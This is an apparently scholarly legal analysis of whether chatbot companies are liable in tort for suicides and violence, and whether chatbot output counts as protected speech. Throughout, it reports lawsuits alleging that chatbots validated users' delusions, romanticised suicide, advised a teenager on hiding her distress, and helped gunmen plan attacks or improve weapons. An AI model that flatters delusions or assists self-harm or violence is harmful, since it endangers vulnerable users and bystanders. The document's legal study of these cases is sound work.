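Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations with people in distress and gives a dangerous reply in ten of them. A jury using the consumer-expectations test might find it defective because of a single reply, just as it might find a car defective because it exploded once at a traffic light. Under the risk-utility test, the reply is only evidence of a defect. The chatbot is not defective if the best feasible design would also have failed ten times, but it may well be if an affordable change would have cut the failures to two.

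A plaintiff might try to avoid this comparison by calling the reply a manufacturing defect, because liability for manufacturing defects does not require an alternative design. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, so an answer that breaks those rules could be compared to the kettle without its screw. But that kettle differs physically from the others on the production line, while the model that gave the bad answer is exactly the one the company meant to release. The published rules describe what the developer was aiming for. A court that treated every departure from them as a defect would favour companies that published vague rules or none.

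For design claims, a failure rate is the better measure, but it depends heavily on which conversations the expert counts. Most messages to a general chatbot are about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, so the failure rate across all messages will look tiny even if the chatbot often fails suicidal users. A jury needs the rate among conversations in which the danger arose.

Longer conversations also carry more risk. If a chatbot gives a vulnerable user a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 messages, and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one in 500 messages is about 39 per cent. The real risk may rise faster. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company that tested only single questions would therefore not have measured the risk over a long conversation.

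Outside tests can supply such evidence. In *Emma v. Google*, the suit over a 13-year-old's conversations with Gemini, the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center cite research by KORA, a non-profit initiative. KORA gave Gemini 3 Flash failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health, and passing marks on only three. The lawyers also say KORA found it to be Google's most dangerous model yet. If that is right, an older Google model is an obvious candidate for the alternative design, since Google had already built it and offered it to the public. Google could respond that the older model was worse at other tasks that users value.

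### Ending conversations about suicide: a worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk-utility comparison might work. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1 million express suicidal intent at some point in a year. The company can install a detector that recognises 90 per cent of them, or 900,000 people. The detector also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99 million, or 1.98 million people, including novelists, nurses and students writing about *Hamlet*.

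The company could end every flagged conversation or let it continue with restrictions. Under those restrictions, the chatbot would stop any role-play, refuse to discuss methods and offer to connect the user to a trained person.

| Invented effects in one year, compared with no safeguard | End the conversation | Restrict it and offer a person |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented because the chatbot no longer encourages or helps | 200 | 160 |
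| Deaths caused because someone loses a conversation that was helping | 120 | 20 |
| Net lives saved | 80 | 140 |
| Suicidal users cut off | 900,000 | 0 |
| Other users wrongly cut off | 1.98 million | 0 |
| Other users who wrongly get a restricted conversation | 0 | 1.98 million |

On these numbers, a chatbot with no safeguard looks defective, since either change saves lives with tolerable drawbacks. Ending the conversation is the worse of the two changes, but a company could not defend its design by proving this. The plaintiff needs only one reasonable alternative and could propose restricting the conversation instead.

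The conclusion depends most on how many deaths result from cutting people off. If that number were 220 instead of 120, ending conversations would cause 20 more deaths a year than it prevented. This number is also the hardest to measure, because a company can't ethically cut off suicidal people at random and count the deaths. The burden of proof may therefore decide the issue. The missing evidence hurts the company in California once the plaintiff has proved causation, but it hurts the plaintiff in a state where the plaintiff must prove that an alternative was reasonable.

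In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert applies the psychosis and mania estimate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. The same calculation for suicidal planning or intent gives 1.35 million.

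Because these signs are rare among users, even an accurate detector would flag more people wrongly than correctly. One that caught 90 per cent of the 1.35 million and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people correctly each week and nearly 9 million incorrectly. This is a strong argument against cutting off everyone flagged, but a much weaker one against showing them a crisis line, which would delay a wrongly flagged user, such as a novelist, by a few seconds.

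The families can cite OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress as evidence that the company knows how often vulnerable people rely on ChatGPT, and OpenAI can cite them to show how many people a crude safeguard would affect. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some of those users would have shown the same signs if they had been writing in a diary. They also depend on OpenAI's own methods of detecting distress, which the plaintiffs' experts will want to examine.

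### What a warning would have to say

A company is liable for failure to warn if it knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, it did not warn them adequately, and an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Warnings are cheap, so the company can rarely argue that giving one would have cost too much.

ChatGPT has long displayed a warning that it can make mistakes. This covers false information, such as a wrong date or an invented court case. It does not mention the psychological dangers the plaintiffs complain about, namely that long conversations might deepen a delusion or make a lonely person dependent. OpenAI may answer that the science is unsettled and that it had no duty to warn of an effect nobody had established when GPT-4o came out. That answer gets weaker with each later case, because OpenAI's own published estimates and the earlier suits put it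 on notice.

Chatbot outputs vary so much that it is hard to decide when to warn users. A warning about suicide at sign-up would reach hundreds of millions of people seeking help with unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets, and most would ignore it. A warning during a conversation could reach the right person at the right moment, but the company would need the same detector as before, with the same errors. A user who already believes that the chatbot is conscious may not believe a notice that it isn't.

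A warning to parents avoids that last difficulty. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. Habib said that the family had thought their son was "totally safe", and that Mathias would not have touched ChatGPT if his father had known of a risk. A jury would have to decide whether to believe that, since almost any bereaved parent would say the same. Habib's suit is one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Mathias died a year after Adam Raine, and if Mathias was using a newer model, Habib could not win just by proving that GPT-4o was defective.

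A warning does not normally excuse a bad design. If a company could have fixed a danger at a reasonable cost, courts generally expect it to have done so instead of just warning users.

### When a statute sets the standard

A statute can reduce how much of this weighing a jury has to do. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a California court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent to the kind of person it was meant to protect. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot easily argue that stopping would have been unreasonable.

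The Shamblins and three other families in the original petition rely on a section of the Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. The word "deliberately" is a serious problem for them because they would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the required state of mind, or persuade a court to attribute it to the company based on its software's output.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, fits such cases better because it imposes duties on companies that do not depend on anyone's intent. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, summarises these duties. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, keep sexually explicit material from them and remind them to take breaks.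 An injured person can sue directly for a violation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) instead includes a negligence count based on the state's business code, which contains SB 243.

Under such a law, a plaintiff need not prove that a suicide protocol was worth adopting, because the legislature has already decided that it was. But SB 243 does not require a company to end a conversation, so it does not settle the choice in the worked example. A company with a poor protocol could also say that it has complied. Compliance would help it against a claim under the statute but would not ordinarily defeat a design claim, since courts usually treat safety statutes as a minimum.

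Emma's parents sue directly under SB 243, among other claims. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) describes the suit as the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on its Chromebook laptops. According to her lawyers, Emma talked to Gemini late into the night and resumed as soon as she woke up, the pattern that break reminders address. They say she asked it how to stop, and they allege that Gemini advised her on hiding her distress from her family and never alerted her parents or the school.

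The alert that saved Emma allegedly came from other software. A former school counsellor, who was still receiving messages from a monitoring program that the school had set up wrongly, warned Emma's parents. Her mother then watched her write a suicide note on the screen before her father reached her. If this account is accurate, it supports the design claim, because a product already in use on Emma's school account had detected the danger.

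The claim under SB 243 also faces obstacles. The law covers companion chatbots, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as chatbots that people use "as friends, mentors, and even romantic partners". Emma was using AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine. Google can argue that a search tool is not a companion, and her parents can answer that it became one for her and that Google designed it to hold long conversations. Her heavy use began in December 2025, before the law was in force, so the claim can cover only what happened from January. Her parents live in North Carolina, according to Law360, and Google may dispute whether a California statute protects a child who used the chatbot in another state. Google would have more trouble denying that it knew she was a minor, since she was logged in to a school account.

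## Causation and harm to people outside the conversation

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defective must still prove that the defect injured someone. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also show that the company owed the injured person a duty of care, which is hardest when that person never used the chatbot. Both requirements remain whether the court classifies the chatbot as a product, a speaker or an agent, though classifying it as a product makes a duty easier to establish.

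### Proving that the reply made a difference

Something is a cause in fact of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The customer who took ibuprofen with warfarin must show that a correct answer would have stopped her, and she probably can, since she asked before taking the tablets. If someone dies by suicide after asking a chatbot about it, his family must persuade a jury that a different reply would have changed what he did, but he may already have decided before he asked.

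In California, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California Supreme Court decision. The conduct need not be the only or main cause, but it ordinarily doesn't count if the harm would have happened anyway. The article also cites *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), in which the court required proof that proper care would probably have saved a woman who died of cancer. Losing a smaller chance of survival was not enough.

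A family could lose under that rule even if the chatbot's design was plainly bad. In the worked example about suicidal users, restricting risky conversations saved a net 140 lives a year, which is good evidence of a defect. But each family would have to prove that their relative would probably have lived with the restriction in place. If it would have saved three in every ten people in the same position, no family could win on the statistics alone. They would need evidence from the conversation, such as messages showing that the user put off an attempt whenever the chatbot urged him to wait. Chat logs often contain more evidence of this kind than families have in other suicide cases.

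Proximate cause is the further requirement that the injury be closely enough connected to the risk that made the defendant's act careless. An intervening act is something the victim or a third person does between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Lawyers call it a superseding cause if it ends the defendant's liability.

### Suicide and crime as breaks in the chain

Judges traditionally regarded suicide as the free choice of the person who died and a crime as the responsibility of the criminal. Either act broke the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. For example, a driver who negligently injured a pedestrian did not have to pay for the pedestrian's suicide a year later.

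There were exceptions. Suicide did not break the chain of causation if the defendant's wrong had made the person so mentally ill that they could not control or understand what they were doing. It also did not excuse a hospital or jail that had custody of the person and was supposed to keep them safe. For crimes, the main exception covers a defendant who was careless because they exposed people to that very crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door broken after several burglaries cannot escape liability for the next one on the ground that the burglar caused the harm.

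Many courts now simply ask whether the suicide or crime was foreseeable. The answer depends heavily on how the lawyers describe the event. OpenAI could certainly foresee that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would be violent, but a plaintiff will find it much harder to show that the company could foresee a particular attack.

### Two lawsuits over one household

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. According to his estate, it told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

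Both estates have sued. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, filed in state court in December 2025. Its suit names OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft as defendants. Edelson PC (2026), the bank's law firm, describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December.

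In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case, arguing that the state case covered the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. His order decides only that both cases can proceed. He did not consider whether ChatGPT caused either death, although the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could give the impression that he did.

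His reasons are still useful because they distinguish between the two deaths. A design that encouraged Soelberg to harm himself did not necessarily lead him to kill someone else. On failure to warn, OpenAI may have known more about the risk of self-harm than about violence towards others. The deaths occurred three weeks before the Raines filed their suit, so neither estate can use the later wave of lawsuits to prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

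The two estates also face different versions of the traditional rule. Lyons has to show that Soelberg's suicide does not defeat the claim. The exception for mental illness fits her account well, since she says ChatGPT deepened his psychosis until he lost touch with reality. But the exception applies only if the defendant's wrong produced the mental state, and OpenAI can use the same account to argue that, if he was already seriously ill, he might have come to believe the same things without a chatbot.

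The bank must show that the murder does not break the causal link between ChatGPT's outputs and Adams's death. It can argue that confirming a paranoid person's beliefs is dangerous because that person may attack an imagined persecutor, much as a broken door is dangerous because a burglar may come through it. If ChatGPT is a product, the bank can also answer the objection that Adams never used it, because California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, in a case about a car whose defective drive shaft sent it into another vehicle. The bank would still have to prove causation.

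### Advice and silence in the Florida State case

A widow is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, blaming the company for what ChatGPT told the gunman and for failing to respond. State authorities say ChatGPT gave him information about guns and ammunition and about when and where he would find the most victims, according to Martin (2026) in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the widow alleges his conversations would have alerted any reasonable person, and that OpenAI either ignored the signs or never built a system to recognise them.

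In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument about warning starts from the general rule in American law that nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, has no legal duty to tell anyone. The rule has exceptions for people in certain relationships, such as a jailer and a prisoner, and for people whose own conduct helped create the danger.

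The widow can therefore establish a duty more easily if she focuses on the advice. Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia* because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, and that reasoning could extend to a chatbot that helps to plan an attack. But focusing on the advice makes causation harder to prove. A student can learn when his campus is busy by walking across it, and the widow would have to show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly. If she instead argues that OpenAI should have called the police, causation is easier to prove, because a timely call might well have prevented the shooting altogether, but she would have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to call.

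"Could not have known" is also ambiguous. It may be true that no employee read the messages before the shooting, but whether a reasonable company would have detected them is a separate question. A jury will have to answer it without letting knowledge of the shooting affect how it interprets the earlier messages.

A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued OpenAI, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. No ruling on OpenAI's motion in the widow's case appears to have been published.

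### Tumbler Ridge and the flagged account

OpenAI cannot give the same answer about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because its employees had read some of the shooter's messages. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025. The company closed the account but did not tell the police because it concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for doing so. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

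Families filed seven complaints in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. They allege that OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's first account considered her a credible threat to real people and urged the company to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that its leaders overruled them. According to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the alleged motive was to avoid revealing how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT. The families are suing OpenAI for negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

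Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. They blame the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, for the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, had been involved (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). By 19 November there were 41 suits, including ones by the province and the local school district.

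OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where one family had already sued in March. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI said in its motion that much of the evidence about causation is in the province, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little.

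The evidence in Canada matters because a claim about a missing warning depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had reported. The families must show that the police would have taken a report in June 2025 seriously, that they had legal grounds to act on it, and that their action would still have protected the school eight months later. The main witnesses would be officers, doctors and teachers who knew Van Rootselaar. If the authorities already knew as much as OpenAI did, another report might have made no difference.

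The families may be able to rely on ChatGPT's responses as well as OpenAI's silence. In November, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives 8 December as the release date. Advice on making weapons and explosives stays out of public view for now. Corley did not rule on liability, but she described ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases".

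### The therapist's duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like the one California imposed on therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Lior (2026) recounts the case in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, decided he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

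California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, so the therapist can owe it to a stranger. Under a later California statute, therapists can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 more that permit them to.

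OpenAI answered Stacey on 18 November with a motion to dismiss all 41 suits. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), it argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is correct, so the statute probably does not apply. But it does not settle whether judges should recognise a similar duty for a different relationship, as they did when they established the therapist's duty. The argument is also awkward given the Lyons suit, which accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

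### Whether the duty fits a company that scans conversations

The best argument for extending *Tarasoff* is that OpenAI had the same knowledge and power that made the therapists in that case responsible. It saw threats that nobody else could see, employed people to assess them, and could close the account or alert someone. OpenAI already says publicly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats, so a duty would not require a new practice. Lior adds that therapists must break a professional promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, whereas a chatbot company owes its users a much weaker duty of confidentiality.

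On the other side, even therapists predict violence badly, though they have years of training and can examine and question their patients. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text from someone they have never met, who may be writing a thriller. Most ChatGPT users are not in anything like therapy, and a court that found a special relationship with every user would have trouble explaining why an email provider or a search engine has no such relationship with its users. Stacey's narrower claim, that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, avoids this problem, but the company would have to work out which users those were.

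A duty to warn is also harder to establish when the victim was not identified beforehand. Poddar named Tarasoff as his target, but California's Supreme Court later refused to extend the duty to a young offender's threat to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, because the authorities could not have known whom to warn. The people on the Florida campus were in much the same position as that child. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that reviewers saw a threat to "real people", and their case will be stronger if the logs identify the school or anyone in it. They can also argue that the police are the obvious people to tell when a threat has no named target.

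A duty limited to accounts that a system has flagged and a human has judged dangerous would address several of these objections. It would cover Tumbler Ridge as the families describe it but probably not Florida State, where the widow has to argue that OpenAI should have noticed. A company could escape the duty by looking less carefully, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness. Even with a duty, the families would have to prove causation, which *Tarasoff* shows can be hard, since the police received a warning about Poddar but released him.

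### What reporting would cost other users

Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology does not establish that the law required OpenAI to do so. A rule requiring such reports would also affect many harmless people. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 900 people, is planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 810 planners and about 900,000 other people. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, OpenAI would still report about 9,000 harmless people to the police, or 11 for every planner. Its staff would also have read private conversations from all 900,000 people wrongly flagged.

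These numbers are invented, and a high threshold for reporting would reduce the false alarms. But it would also miss more attacks, and the families object to OpenAI's threshold. Some of the people reported would be mentally ill, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. Other people might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those it would have persuaded to get help.

Some users already object to having their conversations read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two users allege that outside contractors review conversations without consent and that OpenAI misled them about their privacy. Other suits accuse OpenAI of doing too little with what it reads.

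The constitutional limits are also unclear. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies. But if a law compels a company to search and report users' messages, users could argue that the company is acting for the government. Tim Marple, who used to look for threats at OpenAI, favours mandatory reporting laws, according to Michigan Public (2026). A statute would at least let legislators set the threshold for reporting and decide how long the company may keep the data, which a jury deciding one case after an attack cannot do.

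Federal privacy law has so far given OpenAI little excuse for staying silent. Corley held that the company had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets providers tell the authorities about emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

### An order before anyone died

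On the same day as Seeborg's order, a state judge in San Francisco acted on a threat that had not yet led to violence. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She says that OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and closed his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting.

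Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him to a mental health facility. OpenAI suspended the account again on 8 April, when it says it first learned of the situation. Doe says she had already sent the company a notice of abuse.

Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm, because a temporary order depends mainly on the danger of waiting, how strong the claim looks and the burden on the other side. The burden on OpenAI was very small because it had already suspended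 the account, so the ruling is weak authority for making a company ban a user it wants to keep.

Doe's claim for damages is closer to *Tarasoff* than the shooting cases are, because she was an identifiable target and had asked for help. Her first claim, in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim suits her facts because OpenAI decided to restore the man's account, so she can argue that the company acted and did not merely fail to warn her. OpenAI can reply that a car is much easier to take away than access to a chatbot, because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

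## Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

A plaintiff who can prove a defect, a duty and causation may still lose if the First Amendment bars the claim. The amendment prohibits the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are part of the government. When a company raises it as a defence to a suit over a chatbot's output, the argument has four premises:

1. The output is speech.
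2. Someone has a right in that speech, as its speaker or as a listener.
3. Making the company pay damages restricts that right.
4. No exception applies, such as the one for incitement.

The company needs all four. Even then, a court can uphold a narrow restriction that serves a compelling purpose, but it seldom does so when the law targets what someone said.

Character Technologies used the protected speech defence in *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company comparing the case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games".

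### Families who blamed songs, games and films

For decades, families have sued entertainment companies over suicides and killings, and courts have nearly always rejected the claims. The plaintiffs lost all of the cases below, most of which Judge Conway cited in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
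| *Zamora v. CBS* (1979) | Years of violent television | A 15-year-old killed his 83-year-old neighbour |
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | Songs by Ozzy Osbourne | A 19-year-old died by suicide |
| *Watters v. TSR* (1989) | The role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons | A teenage player died by suicide |
| *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997) | A rap album by Tupac Shakur | A man shot dead a Texas state trooper |
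| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | A martial-arts video game | A player stabbed the plaintiff's son |
| *James v. Meow Media* (2002) | A film, video games and websites | A 14-year-old shot dead three girls at his school |

According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the Washington think tank AEI, Character Technologies said that courts had "consistently" used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims "on the pleadings", before anyone produced evidence. This overstates the record. In *Watters* and *Davidson*, the companies won only at summary judgment, a later stage. The appeals courts in *Watters* and *James* relied mainly on ordinary tort law, such as the absence of a duty of care.

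*McCollum* matters most for the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, because California trial judges must follow published decisions of the state's appeals courts. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protected Osbourne's lyrics, which were not incitement. It distinguished *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), in which a radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence.

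Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not urging any particular listener to act at that moment. A chatbot replies to one person's message within seconds, so a plaintiff can argue that it resembles the radio station more than Osbourne's record.

### Conway's doubt about words from a model

Character Technologies quoted an appeals court's remark that "speech is speech" and compared its characters to those in a video game. Conway would not accept the comparison with games and films without an explanation of "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model), which she said the companies had not given. In her view, they had to show that a chatbot resembles a protected medium in the way that earned that medium its protection. The Supreme Court, for example, protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they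 communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music.

Garcia's lawyers argued that text is speech only if a person intended it to convey a message. They relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a flag-burning case (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). Conway agreed with the companies that courts use that test to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection. But she inferred that words must also be expressive to be protected, and looked for guidance on whether a model's words are expressive.

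Judge Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove or rank posts. Barrett agreed with the majority that such moderation is expressive but raised doubts about automation. If people at a platform decide to exclude posts supporting some position, an algorithm that finds those posts only carries out their choice. Barrett asked whether the same is true when an algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that of such a tool, so she declined to classify it as speech so early in the case.

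Barrett's opinion is weak support. She wrote only for herself and left her questions unanswered, and the tool she imagined removes other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes text. Her questions also concern whether the platform's owner has made a choice, which matters to the owner's right as a speaker. Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to hear, and Conway did not explain why that right should depend on a choice by the company. The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway herself defined speech as something that communicates ideas, and that Garcia's complaint described the chatbots as doing this.

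In August 2026, a federal judge in California answered one of Barrett's questions against the platforms. The judge again refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before a platform shows a child content through an algorithmic feed. Predictive algorithms that show "interesting" content are not protected speech, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A plaintiff could apply this reasoning to a chatbot by proving that the company trained it to say whatever keeps users talking, although a feed selects posts rather than writing them.

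Companies can cite *Search King v. Google* (2003) for the opposite view. A federal trial court in Oklahoma held that the First Amendment protected Google's ranking of a website as an opinion about the site's importance. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) wrongly attributes the decision to the US Supreme Court. Google had allegedly lowered the site's score on purpose, which would be the kind of human choice Barrett was looking for.

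### Users' rights and a talking cat

FIRE knows of no case in which anyone has argued that an AI system has First Amendment rights of its own. Garcia's lawyers nevertheless cited a precedent on non-human speakers, *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). The owners of a cat named Blackie had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and asked the public for contributions. They sued after the city of Augusta, Georgia, made them buy a business licence. A federal appeals court refused to hear a claim about Blackie's own right to free speech because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

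Garcia's lawyers called *Miles* "a large obstacle" for the companies. Character Technologies dismissed it as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote", and was right to do so, because the footnote concerns the cat's right to speak, not whether the public had a right to hear him. Conway cited it only to show that a chatbot is not a person.

She then ruled that the companies could rely on their users' rights. A party to a lawsuit cannot normally assert someone else's rights, but courts often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer seller could challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of men aged 18 to 20, who could not buy weak beer that women of the same age could. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. The result is odd in *Garcia* because the user at the centre of the case was Sewell, whose estate was suing. The company was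 in effect defending its other users, who might lose conversations they valued if Garcia won.

### Why no higher court reviewed the ruling

As *The Listener's First Amendment* explains, Conway refused to classify the output as speech at that stage of the case, but did not present this as a holding. She could still have decided that it was speech after seeing the evidence. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, nevertheless summarised the ruling as meaning that the outputs "are not protected speech". Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, more accurately writes that the court "punted".

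The companies asked for permission to appeal immediately. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends to appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. FIRE argued that whether a model's output is speech is such a question. It also warned that the first rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades. CDT and EFF, two digital rights groups, supported an appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Garcia's side replied that a question can be important without helping to resolve the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

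Conway declined to consider the outside briefs and refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations. Both reasons are fair. Some of Garcia's claims, such as her complaint about missing age checks, did not depend on whether the chatbot's words were speech, and how far the company and its users shape a character's replies is partly a question of fact. But neither reason bears on who was right about speech, and the settlement ended any chance of an ordinary appeal.

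### The case for protection

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the best-known scholarly argument for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They base it on the rights of the developers who shape the output and the users who read it or put it into their own writing.

The argument from readers' rights is the simplest because it applies even if no one chose the words. Its best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, not on any right of its foreign publishers. Someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments about rent control can likewise learn from the answer even if no person wrote it.

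FIRE puts more weight on the people who create the output. It calls the output collaborative because developers decide through training and tuning what counts as a good answer, and users steer the chatbot with each message. It also argues that the First Amendment covers the whole process of producing speech. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), a case about a ban on tattoo parlours, a federal appeals court refused to separate the making of a work from the finished work. If the two were separated, a government could leave authors alone and control the printers. FIRE also finds it inconsistent for some courts to doubt that chatbot output is speech while others hear claims that chatbots have defamed people.

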